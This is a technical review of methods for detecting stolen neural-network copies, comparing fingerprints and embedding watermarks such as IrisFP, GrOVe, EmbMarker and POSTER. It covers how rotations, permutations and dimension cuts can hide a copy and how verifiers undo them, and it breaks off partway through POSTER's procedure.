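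### Simple and elaborate schemes on the same tests

Godinot and colleagues tested shared mistakes against five other schemes on two existing benchmarks, each a collection of victims, surrogates and independent models. ModelReuse contains classifiers of flowers and dog breeds, and SACBench contains the CIFAR-10 models from Guan and colleagues' paper. Two of the other schemes also use variations on an image. ModelDiff compares the answers to an image and to its adversarial version, and ZestOfLIME compares the answers to many partly altered versions. The table gives the share of extracted surrogates that each scheme detected with 100 queries at a false positive rate of 5%.

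| Scheme | Trained on probabilities | Trained on labels | Trained on labels, with adversarial training |
|--|--|--|--|
| Random images | 46% | 7% | 6% |
| IPGuard | 64% | 12% | 2% |
| ModelDiff | 59% | 14% | 16% |
| ZestOfLIME | 74% | 38% | 29% |
| Shared mistakes | 78% | 46% | 92% |
| SAC | 81% | 59% | 100% |

Only SAC did better than shared mistakes on extracted surrogates, and both rely on images that are hard to classify. Over each benchmark as a whole, shared mistakes matched the best existing scheme on SACBench and on the dog breeds, and beat all of them on the flowers. ZestOfLIME was at a disadvantage because it normally uses at least 1,000 queries, but SAC and ModelDiff performed worse with 400 queries than with 100. Mistakes can also improve older methods such as IPGuard, whose detection rate on ModelReuse rose by 10 percentage points when its search started from images that the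 victim gets wrong.

Adversarial training made surrogates easier to detect with SAC and with shared mistakes, even though it should help them escape detection. This is probably because only SACBench includes such surrogates, and SACBench is the easier benchmark. Godinot and colleagues measured how often each pair of models gave different answers to images that the victim got wrong. The surrogates and the independent models formed well-separated groups on SACBench but overlapped heavily on ModelReuse. SACBench's models also varied less, and its pairs, which were built to test SAC, suited that method especially well.

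Much of both benchmarks was also too easy to show which schemes were better. Even random images were enough to detect every unmodified copy, and most schemes detected nearly all the lightly altered ones. An AUC close to 1 on such a collection is therefore weak evidence for an elaborate method, particularly if its inventors did not compare it with a method based on shared mistakes. How well a method detects surrogates trained only on labels is more informative.

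### Several images in one fingerprint

Adversarial methods have improved since then. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places its images close to the point where all the decision boundaries meet. With ten categories, it adjusts an image until the victim gives one chosen category a probability of 30% and each of the other nine about 7.8%. An image near a single boundary might instead get 51% for one category and 49% for another, a lead of only 2 points. The *IrisFP* image has a lead of 22 points, so a small change to the model is less likely to change its label. But it is still close to every boundary, so an independent model, whose boundaries are in different places, may well label it differently.

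Each fingerprint consists of five such images, which differ slightly from one another and have randomly chosen target categories. A model has to reproduce the pattern of labels across the five, which is less likely to happen by chance than matching a single label. The owner then tests the fingerprints on nine altered copies or surrogates of the victim and nine independent models, and keeps the 40 that separate the two groups best. Separation is the difference between the groups' average match rates divided by their typical spread.

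Every fingerprint also gets its own threshold, which lies closer to the average of whichever group varies less. Suppose the surrogates match on 90% of a fingerprint's images on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the independent models on 30%, with a standard deviation of 20. The threshold is then

(0.9/0.1 + 0.3/0.2) / (1/0.1 + 1/0.2) = 0.70

so a suspect must match on at least four of the five images. The final score is the share of the 40 fingerprints that the suspect matches, and a cut-off of 45% to 50% worked best.

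Geng and colleagues tested the method on 120 surrogates and 120 independent models of six designs for each victim. The surrogates included no unmodified copies, which would be the easiest to detect because they give the same answers as the victim. The AUC was between 0.85 and 0.96, depending on the victim's design and data. For one CIFAR-10 victim it was 0.893, so an independent model would outscore a surrogate in roughly one pair in nine. For the same victim, IPGuard scored 0.675 and Peng and colleagues' method scored 0.732. IPGuard did much worse than in its inventors' tests because these surrogates included extracted, adversarially trained and very heavily pruned models.

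The comparison also includes a heuristic attributed to Godinot and colleagues, which has an AUC of 0.710. But Geng and colleagues describe it as generating adversarial examples from misclassified images, whereas the original test uses those images unaltered. The result therefore doesn't show that IrisFP is better than checking whether models make the same mistakes on unaltered images.

Most of IrisFP's advantage seems to come from testing the fingerprints on other models. On the CIFAR-10 victim, single images near the meeting point had an AUC of 0.691, about the same as IPGuard's. Selecting the best of them raised it to 0.748, grouping images into fives raised it to 0.812, and separate thresholds raised it to 0.893. Using more models also helped. For a CIFAR-100 victim, the AUC was 0.792 with one model in each group and 0.918 with twelve. Three of the six designs among the independent test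 models also appeared in the owner's pool, so the results may be somewhat worse for a suspect of an unfamiliar design. Preparing the fingerprints took about an hour, compared with one minute for IPGuard.

IrisFP works only if the suspect shares at least some of the victim's categories, and it becomes less reliable as fewer overlap. According to *UniReFP* (2026), most fingerprinting methods were designed for image classification, and even those for other tasks assume the suspect has the same output structure as the victim. SAC is more flexible, because similarities within one model's outputs don't depend on the names or order of its categories. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) extends SAC to face-recognition models.

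## Comparing embeddings directly

A label reveals very little of what a model has computed. On the citation network DBLP, it shows only which of four categories the suspect model chose for a publication. The graph networks that Waheed and colleagues tested on this dataset also produce an embedding of 256 numbers for each publication, so a verifier can compare about 450,000 numbers across the 1,772 test publications instead of 1,772 labels.

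An encoder turns images or texts into embeddings and does not output labels. To get labels, the verifier has to train a classifier on the embeddings, and those labels then depend partly on the choice of task and training data. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues therefore compared encoders by their embeddings in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022).

Extraction also helps the verifier, because the adversary trains the surrogate to reproduce the victim's embeddings. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for image and text encoders, training that minimises squared error brings the two sets of embeddings closer together. An independent model gets no such training. If it started from different random weights, the 17th number in its embeddings, say, need not encode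 the same thing as the 17th number in the victim's, even if both models learned from the same data.

### The extraction attack

Waheed and colleagues built GrOVe, their fingerprint for graph neural networks, on this difference. They made their surrogates with an attack from Shen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*:

1. The adversary sends the victim a graph of the same kind as its training data and records the embedding of every node.
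2. The adversary trains a new graph network, whose embeddings have as many numbers as the victim's, to minimise the loss below.
3. The adversary trains a classifier on the new network's embeddings, using the nodes' true labels.

The loss is

(1/n) × Σ ‖ĥᵢ − hᵢ‖

where hᵢ is the victim's embedding of node i, ĥᵢ is the surrogate's, and n is the number of nodes. Waheed and colleagues call this the mean squared error, but the formula they print averages the distances without squaring them. Squaring would put more weight on the nodes that the surrogate imitates worst. Either version is zero only when the two models' embeddings are identical.

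In a harder variant, the adversary knows the nodes' features but not the edges. The adversary guesses the edges by linking nodes with similar features, refines this guess by further training, and proceeds as before. In both variants, the surrogates' accuracy in GrOVe's tests was on average within five percentage points of the victim's, and the surrogates gave the same label as the victim on 83% to 95% of nodes.

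### Why plain distances failed

Waheed and colleagues first checked by eye whether embeddings could identify a copy. They used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. In 108 combinations of a victim, a surrogate and an independent model, the victim's points overlapped with the surrogate's and lay apart from the independent model's. This held even when the independent model had the same design and training data as the victim, so the overlap seemed to come from copying the model and not just from using the same data.

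The obvious test is to measure the distance between the two models' embeddings of each node and flag the suspect if the distances are small. This test had high error rates because the distances for surrogates and for independent models, though distributed differently, overlapped heavily. The t-SNE plots did not show this overlap because t-SNE does not preserve distances.

An invented example with three numbers per embedding shows how a distance can hide a useful difference:

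| Model | Embedding of one node | Squared differences from the victim | Distance |
|--|--|--|--|
| Victim | (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) | | |
| Surrogate | (2.9, 0.5, 1.1) | (0.81, 0, 0.01) | 0.91 |
| Independent model | (2.1, 1.3, 0.6) | (0.01, 0.64, 0.16) | 0.90 |

The independent model is slightly closer to the victim by distance. But suppose surrogates of this victim usually differ from it in the first number and match it almost exactly in the second. A large difference in the second number would then be good evidence of independence, while a large difference in the first would be weak evidence. The distance loses this information because it adds all the differences together.

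### A learned comparison

GrOVe therefore gives the separate squared differences to a small neural network, which learns how to weigh them. The verifier trains this network, the similarity classifier, for one particular victim:

1. The verifier trains several surrogates of the victim and several independent models.
2. The verifier sends the same nodes to all of them and to the victim.
3. For each node, the verifier subtracts a model's embedding from the victim's, number by number, and squares the results. The list is an example of "similar" if the model is a surrogate and of "not similar" if it is independent.
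4. The similarity classifier learns to tell the two kinds of list apart.

Every node provides one training example per model, so a few models yield thousands of examples. To test a suspect, the verifier computes the same lists for the suspect and the victim. If the classifier classifies more than half the nodes as similar, the verifier concludes that the suspect is a surrogate.

The exact threshold hardly matters, because the classifier typically judged about 90% of the nodes similar for a surrogate and about 10% for an independent model. On DBLP, that would be about 1,595 nodes for a surrogate and 177 for an independent model, with the threshold at 886.

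### Results and cost

Waheed and colleagues tested GrOVe on six datasets and three network designs: GraphSAGE, GIN and GAT. GIN adds up the neighbours' information instead of averaging it, and GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. To make the test hard, they trained the victim and the independent models on the same 40% of each dataset's nodes, and the surrogates on a different 40%. They used another 10% to measure accuracy and the last 10% to compare embeddings.

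For each victim, the similarity classifier learned from two surrogates and three independent models. The researchers then tested it on 18 new surrogates and 27 new independent models, and ran each experiment five times. It missed no surrogates on any dataset. This included surrogates from the attack without edges, which it had not seen in training. The false positive rates were low but not always zero:

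| Dataset | Nodes compared | False positive rate | Time to prepare the test |
|--|--|--|--|
| ACM (research papers) | 303 | 2.2% | 48–50 minutes |
| Citeseer (research papers) | 412 | 0% | 50–55 minutes |
| Amazon (photography products) | 765 | 3.4% | 55–58 minutes |
| DBLP (research papers) | 1,772 | 0% | 62–70 minutes |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 1,972 | 0.2% | 64–66 minutes |
| Coauthor (physicists) | 3,449 | 0% | 176–178 minutes |

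The Amazon figure is uncertain by 2.9 points either way, but it shows that the test's errors cluster in particular models. If each of the 765 nodes had a separate 10% chance of looking similar by accident, an independent model would almost never reach a majority, yet 3.4% of independent models did. Comparing more nodes would not stop the test from wrongly flagging such a model, though training the classifier on more independent models might.

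The independent models in the test also had the same three designs as the models used to train the classifier, and differed from them only in their random starting weights. The results are therefore strong evidence that GrOVe can recognize a model as independent when it was trained on the victim's own data, but weaker evidence that it can do so when the model's design is unfamiliar.

The preparation times are for a version of GrOVe that also learns from pruned surrogates, on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. The times include training six independent models, two surrogates and the pruned versions of these, one after another. Preparing the test took 8 to 12 times as long as training the victim. Waheed and colleagues consider this reasonable because the verifier only has to do it when a dispute arises. It is practical when the victim trains in six minutes, as on ACM, but not for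 a large language model.

### Direct comparisons of image encoders

For image encoders, a much simpler comparison has worked. Dziedzic and colleagues took 20,000 of the victim's training images and computed their embeddings with both the victim and the suspect encoder. They subtracted each encoder's average embedding, scaled every resulting embedding to length 1, and averaged the cosine similarity between the two encoders' embeddings of the same image. Surrogates scored between 0.39 and 0.95, depending on the victim and on the images the adversary used as queries. Independent encoders scored below 0.01.

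For embeddings of length 1, cosine similarity and distance are two forms of the same measurement:

‖a − b‖ = √(2 × (1 − cos(a, b)))

A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of 0.32, a similarity of 0.39 to 1.10, and a similarity of 0 to 1.41. The weakest of these surrogates was only about a fifth closer to the victim than an unrelated encoder, but the average over thousands of images was still enough to detect it.

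Centring and scaling may have helped this method succeed where plain distances had failed for graphs, by removing differences unrelated to copying, such as one model producing larger numbers overall. The test was also easier, because these independent encoders had trained on different data from the victim's. Centred cosine similarity would be a useful baseline for GrOVe because it needs no similarity classifier.

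*StegGuard* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is another learned comparison. The owner trains two small networks around the unchanged victim encoder. One hides a random string of bits in an image, with little visible change, and the other recovers the bits from the victim's embedding of that image. The verifier then replaces the victim with the suspect. If the second network still recovers the bits with few errors, the suspect encodes images in much the same way as the victim and is probably a copy. This is still an intrinsic fingerprint, because the bits are hidden in the queries and the owner does not alter the model. Training the two networks requires only the victim, but the owner still has to find out how many errors to expect from an independent encoder.

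*CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference models. It measures mutual information, which is how much one model's embeddings reveal about the other's, and calculates a threshold for it from a formula. The method perfectly separated surrogates from independent models for four designs of CIFAR-10 classifier, and a check took about 22 seconds. But the formula requires the owner to add random noise to the victim's embeddings, so the method is not purely intrinsic. Its guarantee also covers only errors in estimating the mutual information, not whether every independent model falls below the threshold. The independent models in its tests had quite different training set-ups from the victim's.

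### What a direct comparison assumes

GrOVe and cosine similarity both compare the suspect's and victim's embeddings position by position, so both models must order their numbers the same way. Extraction normally ensures this, since its loss also compares the numbers in order, but the adversary can easily undo it. Suppose the victim's embedding of a review is (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), and the surrogate imitates the victim perfectly but swaps the first two numbers in all its embeddings. The squared differences are then (0.64, 0.64, 0) instead of all zeros. In one of Dziedzic and colleagues' tests, shuffling the numbers in a surrogate's embeddings reduced its cosine similarity to the victim from 0.504 to 0.002, the level of an independent encoder.

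Waheed and colleagues anticipated such changes and let the verifier inspect the suspect model for unusual layers that transform its output, but this requires more than black-box access. Inspection may also fail because, as Nandakumar and Chakrabarti note, an adversary can train the surrogate on transformed embeddings from the start, which leaves no separate layer to find.

The two embeddings must also have the same length, because the comparison subtracts one from the other. GrOVe's tests always met this condition, because Shen, He and colleagues' attack gives the surrogate's embeddings the same length as the victim's. Elsewhere, the lengths can easily differ. Of Dziedzic and colleagues' victim encoders, the one trained on ImageNet returns 2,048 numbers per image and the one trained on CIFAR-10 returns 512, so a verifier could not compare those two directly. A difference in length is not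 evidence that a model wasn't copied, since a copier can choose a different length as freely as an honest developer can.

The last assumption is that the surrogate imitates the victim closely, but cosine similarity still works when the imitation is fairly poor. When Dziedzic and colleagues extracted the ImageNet encoder with 250,000 ImageNet queries, the surrogate's similarity to the victim was 0.78. It was 0.29 with 5,000 queries and 0.21 with 500 queries from CIFAR-10. Even 0.21 is about a hundred times the score of the independent encoders for this victim.

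GrOVe may be less tolerant, because its classifier learns to recognise surrogates from close imitations. Waheed and colleagues concede that it could miss surrogates from an attack that imitates the victim less faithfully, though they knew of no such attack on graph networks. Shen, He and colleagues distinguish an adversary who wants to reproduce the victim's behaviour, including its mistakes, from one who wants a model that is as accurate as the victim, and the second doesn't have to imitate it closely.

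A later attack on graph networks imitates the victim's embeddings less strictly. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, pass the victim's and the surrogate's embeddings through an extra network, a projection head, and compare the results by cosine similarity. Training raises the similarity between the two models' results for the same node and lowers it for different nodes. Before projection, the surrogate's embeddings have as many dimensions as the victim's, but their values can differ in any way that the projection head removes.

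Adversaries may prefer this attack even if they aren't trying to avoid detection, because it outperformed the older attack with less than half as many queries. In one case, its surrogate's accuracy was 36.8 percentage points higher. Its surrogates may still resemble the victim closely enough for GrOVe to detect them. The encoders that Dziedzic and colleagues extracted also learned by contrasting different inputs, and their embeddings still aligned with the victim's. However, that training compared embeddings directly, without a projection head, so the result may not apply to this attack. A verifier who uses GrOVe should therefore train the similarity classifier on surrogates from both attacks.

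## How rotation, scaling and changes of dimension hide a copy

Swapping two numbers in every embedding is the simplest way to defeat a position-by-position comparison, but many other changes also work. An adversary loses little by making them because only the geometric relationships between embeddings matter. *HaloMark* (2026) uses this fact for a watermark in which the owner rotates an embedding in a secret way, changes selected numbers and rotates it back.

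### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

Think of each embedding as an arrow from the origin. A rotation turns all the arrows together, replacing each embedding e with Re, where R is a matrix that satisfies RᵀR = I. For any two embeddings p and q, the dot product stays the same:

(Rp)·(Rq) = pᵀRᵀRq = p·q

Lengths, distances and angles can all be computed from dot products, so a rotation preserves them too. A linear classifier scores an embedding by its dot product with a list of weights w. By the same equation, the weights Rw give the rotated embeddings the same scores as w gave the originals. A customer doesn't need to know R, because training a classifier on the rotated embeddings can find these weights.

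If the training loss depends only on dot products, or on the scores of a linear layer trained alongside the embeddings, every rotated version of a solution has the same loss. So two independently trained models that learned the same geometry would probably still have different embedding values.

Rotating three embeddings of two numbers each by 90 degrees changes every (x, y) to (−y, x). The same rotation changes the classifier's weights from (2, 1) to (−1, 2).

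| Original | Rotated | Cosine between the two | Score before | Score after |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each embedding is now at a right angle to the original, so the cosine similarity between the two is zero. But the third embedding is still 0.89 from the first and 0.63 from the second, and the classifier's scores have not changed.

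With more dimensions, the adversary doesn't have to choose the angle carefully. A random rotation points an embedding of length 1 in a random direction. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine between the rotated embedding and any fixed direction, including its old one, is therefore typically about 1/√d in size. That is 0.35 for 8 dimensions, 0.06 for 256 and 0.03 for 1,536.

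### What each transformation preserves

| Transformation | What stays the same | What a user may lose |
|--|--|--|
| Permutation (reordering the numbers) | Lengths, distances and angles | Nothing |
| Rotation | Lengths, distances and angles | Accuracy in methods that use single numbers, such as decision trees |
| Scaling (multiplying everything by one factor) | Angles and ratios of distances | Fixed distance thresholds, until the user rescales them |
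| Translation (adding the same vector to everything) | Distances | Meaningful cosine similarities |
| Multiplication by an invertible matrix | The scores of a suitably adjusted linear classifier | Accuracy in search and grouping |
| Padding with zeros, then rotating | Lengths, distances and angles | Storage space and speed |
| A non-linear, increasing function of each number | The order of the values at each position | Accuracy in most tasks, by an amount that depends on the function |

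A linear classifier can compensate for a translation by changing its constant term, but search by cosine similarity can't. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a cosine of −1, but adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (9, 10), whose cosine is 0.995. A customer or a verifier can remove the translation by subtracting the average embedding. The centred cosine similarity that Dziedzic and colleagues used already cancels translation and scaling, but not rotation.

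An invertible matrix A can stretch some directions more than others. A linear classifier still gives the same scores if its weights w are replaced with (A⁻¹)ᵀw, but an embedding's nearest neighbour may change. If A multiplies the first number of each embedding by 10, the three embeddings in the example become (10, 0), (0, 1) and (6, 0.8). The third was closer to the second, but it is now 4.1 from the first and 6.0 from the second.

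Non-linear functions can distort distances even more. The exponential function turns the gap between 0 and 1 into about 1.7 and the gap between 5 and 6 into about 255.

To limit such distortion in their main theoretical result, Nandakumar and Chakrabarti require positive constants c and C such that, for any two embeddings v₁ and v₂, the disguise φ satisfies

c‖v₁ − v₂‖ ≤ ‖φ(v₁) − φ(v₂)‖ ≤ C‖v₁ − v₂‖

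The ratio C/c measures how unevenly φ stretches distances. It is 1 for a rotation or for scaling by any factor, and 10 for the matrix above. A map that sends every embedding to zero would need c = 0, which the condition rules out. φ must also map the zero vector to zero, which excludes translations even though they preserve distances.

### What the disguise costs in accuracy

Zhang and colleagues measured the cost of rotation, scaling and translation together. They turned all the embeddings by a random angle of up to 180 degrees in either direction, multiplied them by a random factor between 0.1 and 10, and added a random vector. They then measured accuracy on downstream tasks, averaged over ten runs:

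| Task | Numbers per embedding | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|--|--|--|--|
| Matching faces (MobileNet) | 128 | 98.23% | 98.12% |
| Matching faces (Inception-ResNet) | 128 | 98.78% | 98.70% |
| Detecting spam (Enron) | 1,536 | 96.32% | 94.80% |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST2) | 1,536 | 95.78% | 94.86% |
| Sorting news by topic (AG News) | 1,536 | 95.20% | 94.26% |
| Sorting news by category (MIND) | 1,536 | 79.16% | 76.32% |

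Accuracy fell by about 0.1 points on faces and by between 0.9 and 2.8 points on text. In principle it should not fall at all, since the classifier's first layer could undo all three changes. It presumably falls because training works less well on numbers that are badly scaled or far from zero. If so, a customer could recover most of the lost accuracy by standardising the embeddings first.

The size of the translations is unclear. Zhang and colleagues say they drew each component of the added vector from the range −10 to 10. With 1,536 components, the average squared distance between the surrogate's embeddings and the victim's would be about 51,000, but they report about 25 for the text tasks. The adverse effects they measured may therefore come from much smaller translations.

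Even a squared distance of 25 is more than enough to hide a copy from a direct comparison, since two unrelated embeddings of length 1 are typically at a squared distance of about 2. Before the transformation, the surrogates' average squared distance from the victim was between 0.02 and 0.29. Afterwards, they were further from the victim than an unrelated model would normally be.

Reordering the numbers in a text embedding does not measurably reduce accuracy. In *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) moved every number 100 places along, wrapping the last ones round to the start. Across four watermarks and four datasets, accuracy changed by between −0.23 and +0.39 points, which looks like noise.

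The same experiments included WET, a watermark in which the owner multiplies every embedding by a secret matrix. The resulting embeddings had an average cosine similarity between −0.015 and 0.010 with the originals, so they looked unrelated, but accuracy was at most 0.52 points lower than without a watermark. An adversary could multiply a surrogate's embeddings by a matrix of this kind with a similarly small loss of accuracy, at least if customers use the embeddings for classification.

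### Fewer dimensions

An adversary can also shorten the embeddings. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti assume that adversaries will avoid this because it loses information. This assumption is reasonable for their graph networks, most of which output only eight numbers per node, but less so for text encoders, whose embeddings are much longer and often contain redundant information.

Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six text encoders on 26 tasks. With half the numbers in each embedding removed at random, the encoders kept about 95% of their performance in classification and 90% in retrieval (finding relevant documents). One encoder kept 90% of its performance after losing the last 90% of its numbers. This is partly because many of the numbers make results slightly worse. In one encoder with 1,024 numbers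 per embedding, removing any one of 430 numbers improved the average classification score.

How many dimensions an adversary can cut from embeddings depends on what customers use them for. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) found that shortening embeddings hurt classification least, then clustering, and hurt retrieval and sentence similarity more. Two of the models they tested classified texts almost as well with eight numbers per embedding, 0.2% of the original length.

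Some developers now design embeddings to be shortened. According to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding use a training method that makes the first part of an embedding useful by itself. A service is therefore not suspicious just because it returns shorter embeddings than the victim's.

### How GrOVe's comparison holds up

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti tested how these transformations affect GrOVe, which classifies the squared differences between the victim's and the suspect's embeddings. On 14 datasets, they paired surrogates with independent models and used GrOVe's scores to determine which model in each pair looked more like a copy. They then transformed the surrogate's embeddings and checked whether the result changed. The table shows the share of results that changed for each network architecture.

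| Transformation of the surrogate | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | ARMA | MixHop |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Permute | 0% | 4% | 4% | 15% | 0% |
| Rotate | 0% | 4% | 10% | 16% | 0% |
| Rotate and scale by 5 | 0% | 32% | 28% | 48% | 0% |
| Multiply by a random matrix | 0% | 18% | 29% | 35% | 0% |
| The same, then scale each number by a random factor from 1 to 10 | 7% | 52% | 50% | 53% | 8% |
| Add up to 10 to each number | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
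| Apply the exponential function to each number | 0% | 7% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Apply the sigmoid function to each number | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expand to five times as many dimensions | No result | No result | No result | No result | No result |

These percentages measure how often the order of two scores changed, not how often GrOVe misclassified a model at a fixed threshold. Suppose a rotation reduces the share of a surrogate's nodes that GrOVe classifies as similar from 90% to 40%, while an independent model's share is 10%. The surrogate still scores higher, but it is now below GrOVe's threshold of half the nodes, so GrOVe would miss it. The order can also change without the surrogate escaping, if both models are above the threshold. So the 16% for rotation is not the share of rotated copies that GrOVe would miss, and the zeros don't show that it would catch every copy.

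GrOVe fails completely only when the number of dimensions changes, because it then has no differences to compute. Three of the 20 transformations that Nandakumar and Chakrabarti tried change the dimension. They count each of these as a 100% failure, which accounts for 15 percentage points of GrOVe's average failure rates, which range from 15% to 26%.

Rotation had a surprisingly small effect in this test, given how thoroughly it rearranges the numbers, possibly because GrOVe's scores depended heavily on the overall size of the embeddings, which a rotation preserves. The sigmoid function squeezes every number to between 0 and 1 and so destroys most of the agreement between a surrogate and the victim, but it changed no comparisons. This would make sense if the independent models' embeddings differed from the victim's by much more than the size of the victim's own numbers. Scaling by 5 enlarges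 the surrogate's differences from the victim too, and it changed many more comparisons for three of the five designs.

GrOVe may also have performed better because the embeddings were short. Eleven of the 14 datasets used eight dimensions, where a randomly rotated embedding typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with the original. GrOVe's own tests used 256 dimensions, where the typical cosine is about 0.06, so rotation might impair GrOVe more there.

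Adding rotated surrogates to GrOVe's training examples is unlikely to help it recognise rotated copies. Waheed and colleagues used this kind of training against pruning and suggest it could also help against future evasion techniques. But a rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 independent angles, so a verifier can't cover the possibilities with examples. Also, after a random rotation, a perfect copy's embeddings differ from the victim's in much the same way as an unrelated model's embeddings of similar size.

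### Embedding watermarks under the same transformations

Rotation can also disrupt a watermark if the owner checks it against fixed coordinates. EmbMarker, a watermark for services that sell text embeddings, originally worked this way. Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Copying My Model?*, describe the procedure:

1. The owner chooses 20 trigger words, each of which occurs in 0.5% to 1% of texts, and a secret target embedding t.
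2. When a customer's text contains trigger words, the service mixes t into its embedding e, returning (1 − Q)e + Qt scaled to length 1. The share Q is a quarter for each different trigger word, up to a maximum of 1.
3. A surrogate trained on these embeddings learns to move texts with trigger words towards t.
4. To test a suspect, the owner sends it some texts made up of four trigger words and others made up of four ordinary words.

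The score is the average cosine with t for the trigger texts minus the average for the ordinary texts. For surrogates on four datasets, the score was between 0.041 and 0.129. For models trained on unmarked embeddings, it was close to zero. Accuracy on downstream tasks hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues point out that an adversary can reverse this score by changing the sign of every number in the embeddings. Since cos(−e, t) = −cos(e, t), both averages change sign, and a score of 0.041 becomes −0.041. For embeddings with an even number of dimensions, such as the 1,536 here, this is a rotation, and a classifier can compensate by changing the sign of its weights. An owner could guard against this by also treating large negative scores as suspicious, but a random rotation would usually bring the score close to zero.

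However, this argument applies only to the original version. Peng, Yi and colleagues had already conceded the weakness and proposed a remedy. The owner makes t the embedding of a secret text, then during the test obtains the suspect's embedding of that text and uses it in place of t. The adversary has rotated both embeddings in the same way, so the cosine between them is unchanged. When the adversary shifted all the numbers by one place, the new version still gave scores between 0.025 and 0.086, clear enough to identify the copies.

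Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *RegionMarker*, rate EmbMarker, but not WET, as resistant to permutations and the removal of dimensions. To check for WET's watermark, the owner applies the inverse of the secret matrix to the suspect's embeddings and compares the results with the original embeddings. This works only if the numbers are still in their original order. On film reviews, shifting the numbers by 100 places reduced WET's score from 0.896 to −0.006. Chen and colleagues also found that WET failed after such a shift, while WARDEN and EspeW, two relatives of EmbMarker, still worked. Both also survived a cut from 1,536 numbers to 1,024, which reduced accuracy by at most 0.56 points. WET's owner can't run the check on shortened embeddings because the matrix no longer fits.

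The graph watermark PreGIP benefits in the same way as the revised EmbMarker, because its score uses only distances between the suspect's own embeddings. In Nandakumar and Chakrabarti's test, permutation, rotation, scaling and padding changed none of PreGIP's comparisons, but raising every number to the fifth power changed between 16% and 77% of the comparisons. The revised EmbMarker's guarantee is also limited, because it covers only transformations that preserve cosine similarity. For example, adding the same large vector to every embedding brings all cosines close to 1 and would shrink the score unless the owner centred the embeddings first.

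### Inspecting the suspect model

Waheed and colleagues let the verifier inspect the suspect model for added layers that could disguise a copy. The responder hands over the model, and the verifier checks that it is the registered version and that the deployed service gives exactly the same outputs, which rules out a transformation applied afterwards.

The responder has to cooperate, and even a falsely accused company must expose its model. Waheed and colleagues suggest that the verifier could instead use secure hardware, or cryptographic proofs that establish facts about a model without revealing it, but they don't design such a system. They also suggest that regulation or insurance against model theft might lead companies to register.

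Even someone with full access to the copy may find nothing unusual. Many encoders end in a linear layer, which computes Wz + b from the previous layer's output z. To rotate the embeddings, an adversary can replace W with RW and b with Rb, which adds no layer and leaves the size and form of the existing one unchanged. Scaling, translation, multiplication by any matrix and padding can be built into the same layer, though padding makes it wider. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti's alternative, training the surrogate on transformed embeddings from the start, can also hide non-linear transformations.

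Waheed and colleagues tried to disguise each surrogate's embeddings during training by pushing its outputs towards a bell-shaped distribution without losing accuracy. The outputs barely changed, and GrOVe detected every copy. They conjecture that a surrogate which closely matches the victim's predictions must also produce similar embeddings. Rotation is a counterexample, because rotating a surrogate's embeddings and its classifier together leaves its labels unchanged.

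## Comparing embeddings after alignment or by their relative geometry

A verifier who suspects a rotation can estimate it and undo it before comparing the embeddings. The verifier can instead compare something that a rotation doesn't change, such as how close each model's embeddings of different inputs are to one another.

### Finding the best rotation

To estimate a rotation, the verifier sends the same inputs to both models. Let pᵢ be the suspect's embedding of input i and qᵢ the victim's. The best-fitting rotation R is the one that minimises

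Σ ‖Rpᵢ − qᵢ‖² = Σ ‖pᵢ‖² + Σ ‖qᵢ‖² − 2 Σ qᵢᵀRpᵢ

The lengths of the embeddings don't depend on R, so the verifier only has to maximize Σ qᵢᵀRpᵢ. This sum equals tr(RH), where H = Σ pᵢqᵢᵀ and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

A singular value decomposition splits H into USVᵀ. U and V preserve lengths and angles, and S has non-negative numbers s₁, s₂, … on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Substituting this gives

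tr(RH) = tr(SM) = s₁M₁₁ + s₂M₂₂ + …, where M = VᵀRU

M also preserves lengths, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry of M is 1. M is then the identity matrix, so R = VUᵀ.

In the earlier example, a rotation by 90 degrees turned (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). The squared distances between the old and new embeddings add up to 6. For these points, s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, so the best rotation, which turns every embedding back by 90 degrees, reduces the total to 3 + 3 − 2 × (2 + 1) = 0.

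VUᵀ can also include a reflection. Swapping two numbers in every embedding is a reflection, so the same formula can undo any permutation.

### How POSTER tests a suspect

Zhang and colleagues built a fingerprint called POSTER on this calculation. It treats each model's embeddings as a cloud of points and works as follows:

1. The verifier estimates the scale. Embedding services usually return embeddings of length 1, which lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin. Rotation, scaling and translation turn this into another sphere, with centre c and radius r. Every point on it satisfies −2p·c + (c·c − r²) = −‖p‖², which is linear in the unknowns c and (c·c − r²), so ordinary least squares can find them. The verifier then divides the suspect's embeddings by r.
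2. The verifier subtracts each cloud's average, which removes any translation.
3. The verifier finds the best rotation and applies it to the suspect's embeddings.
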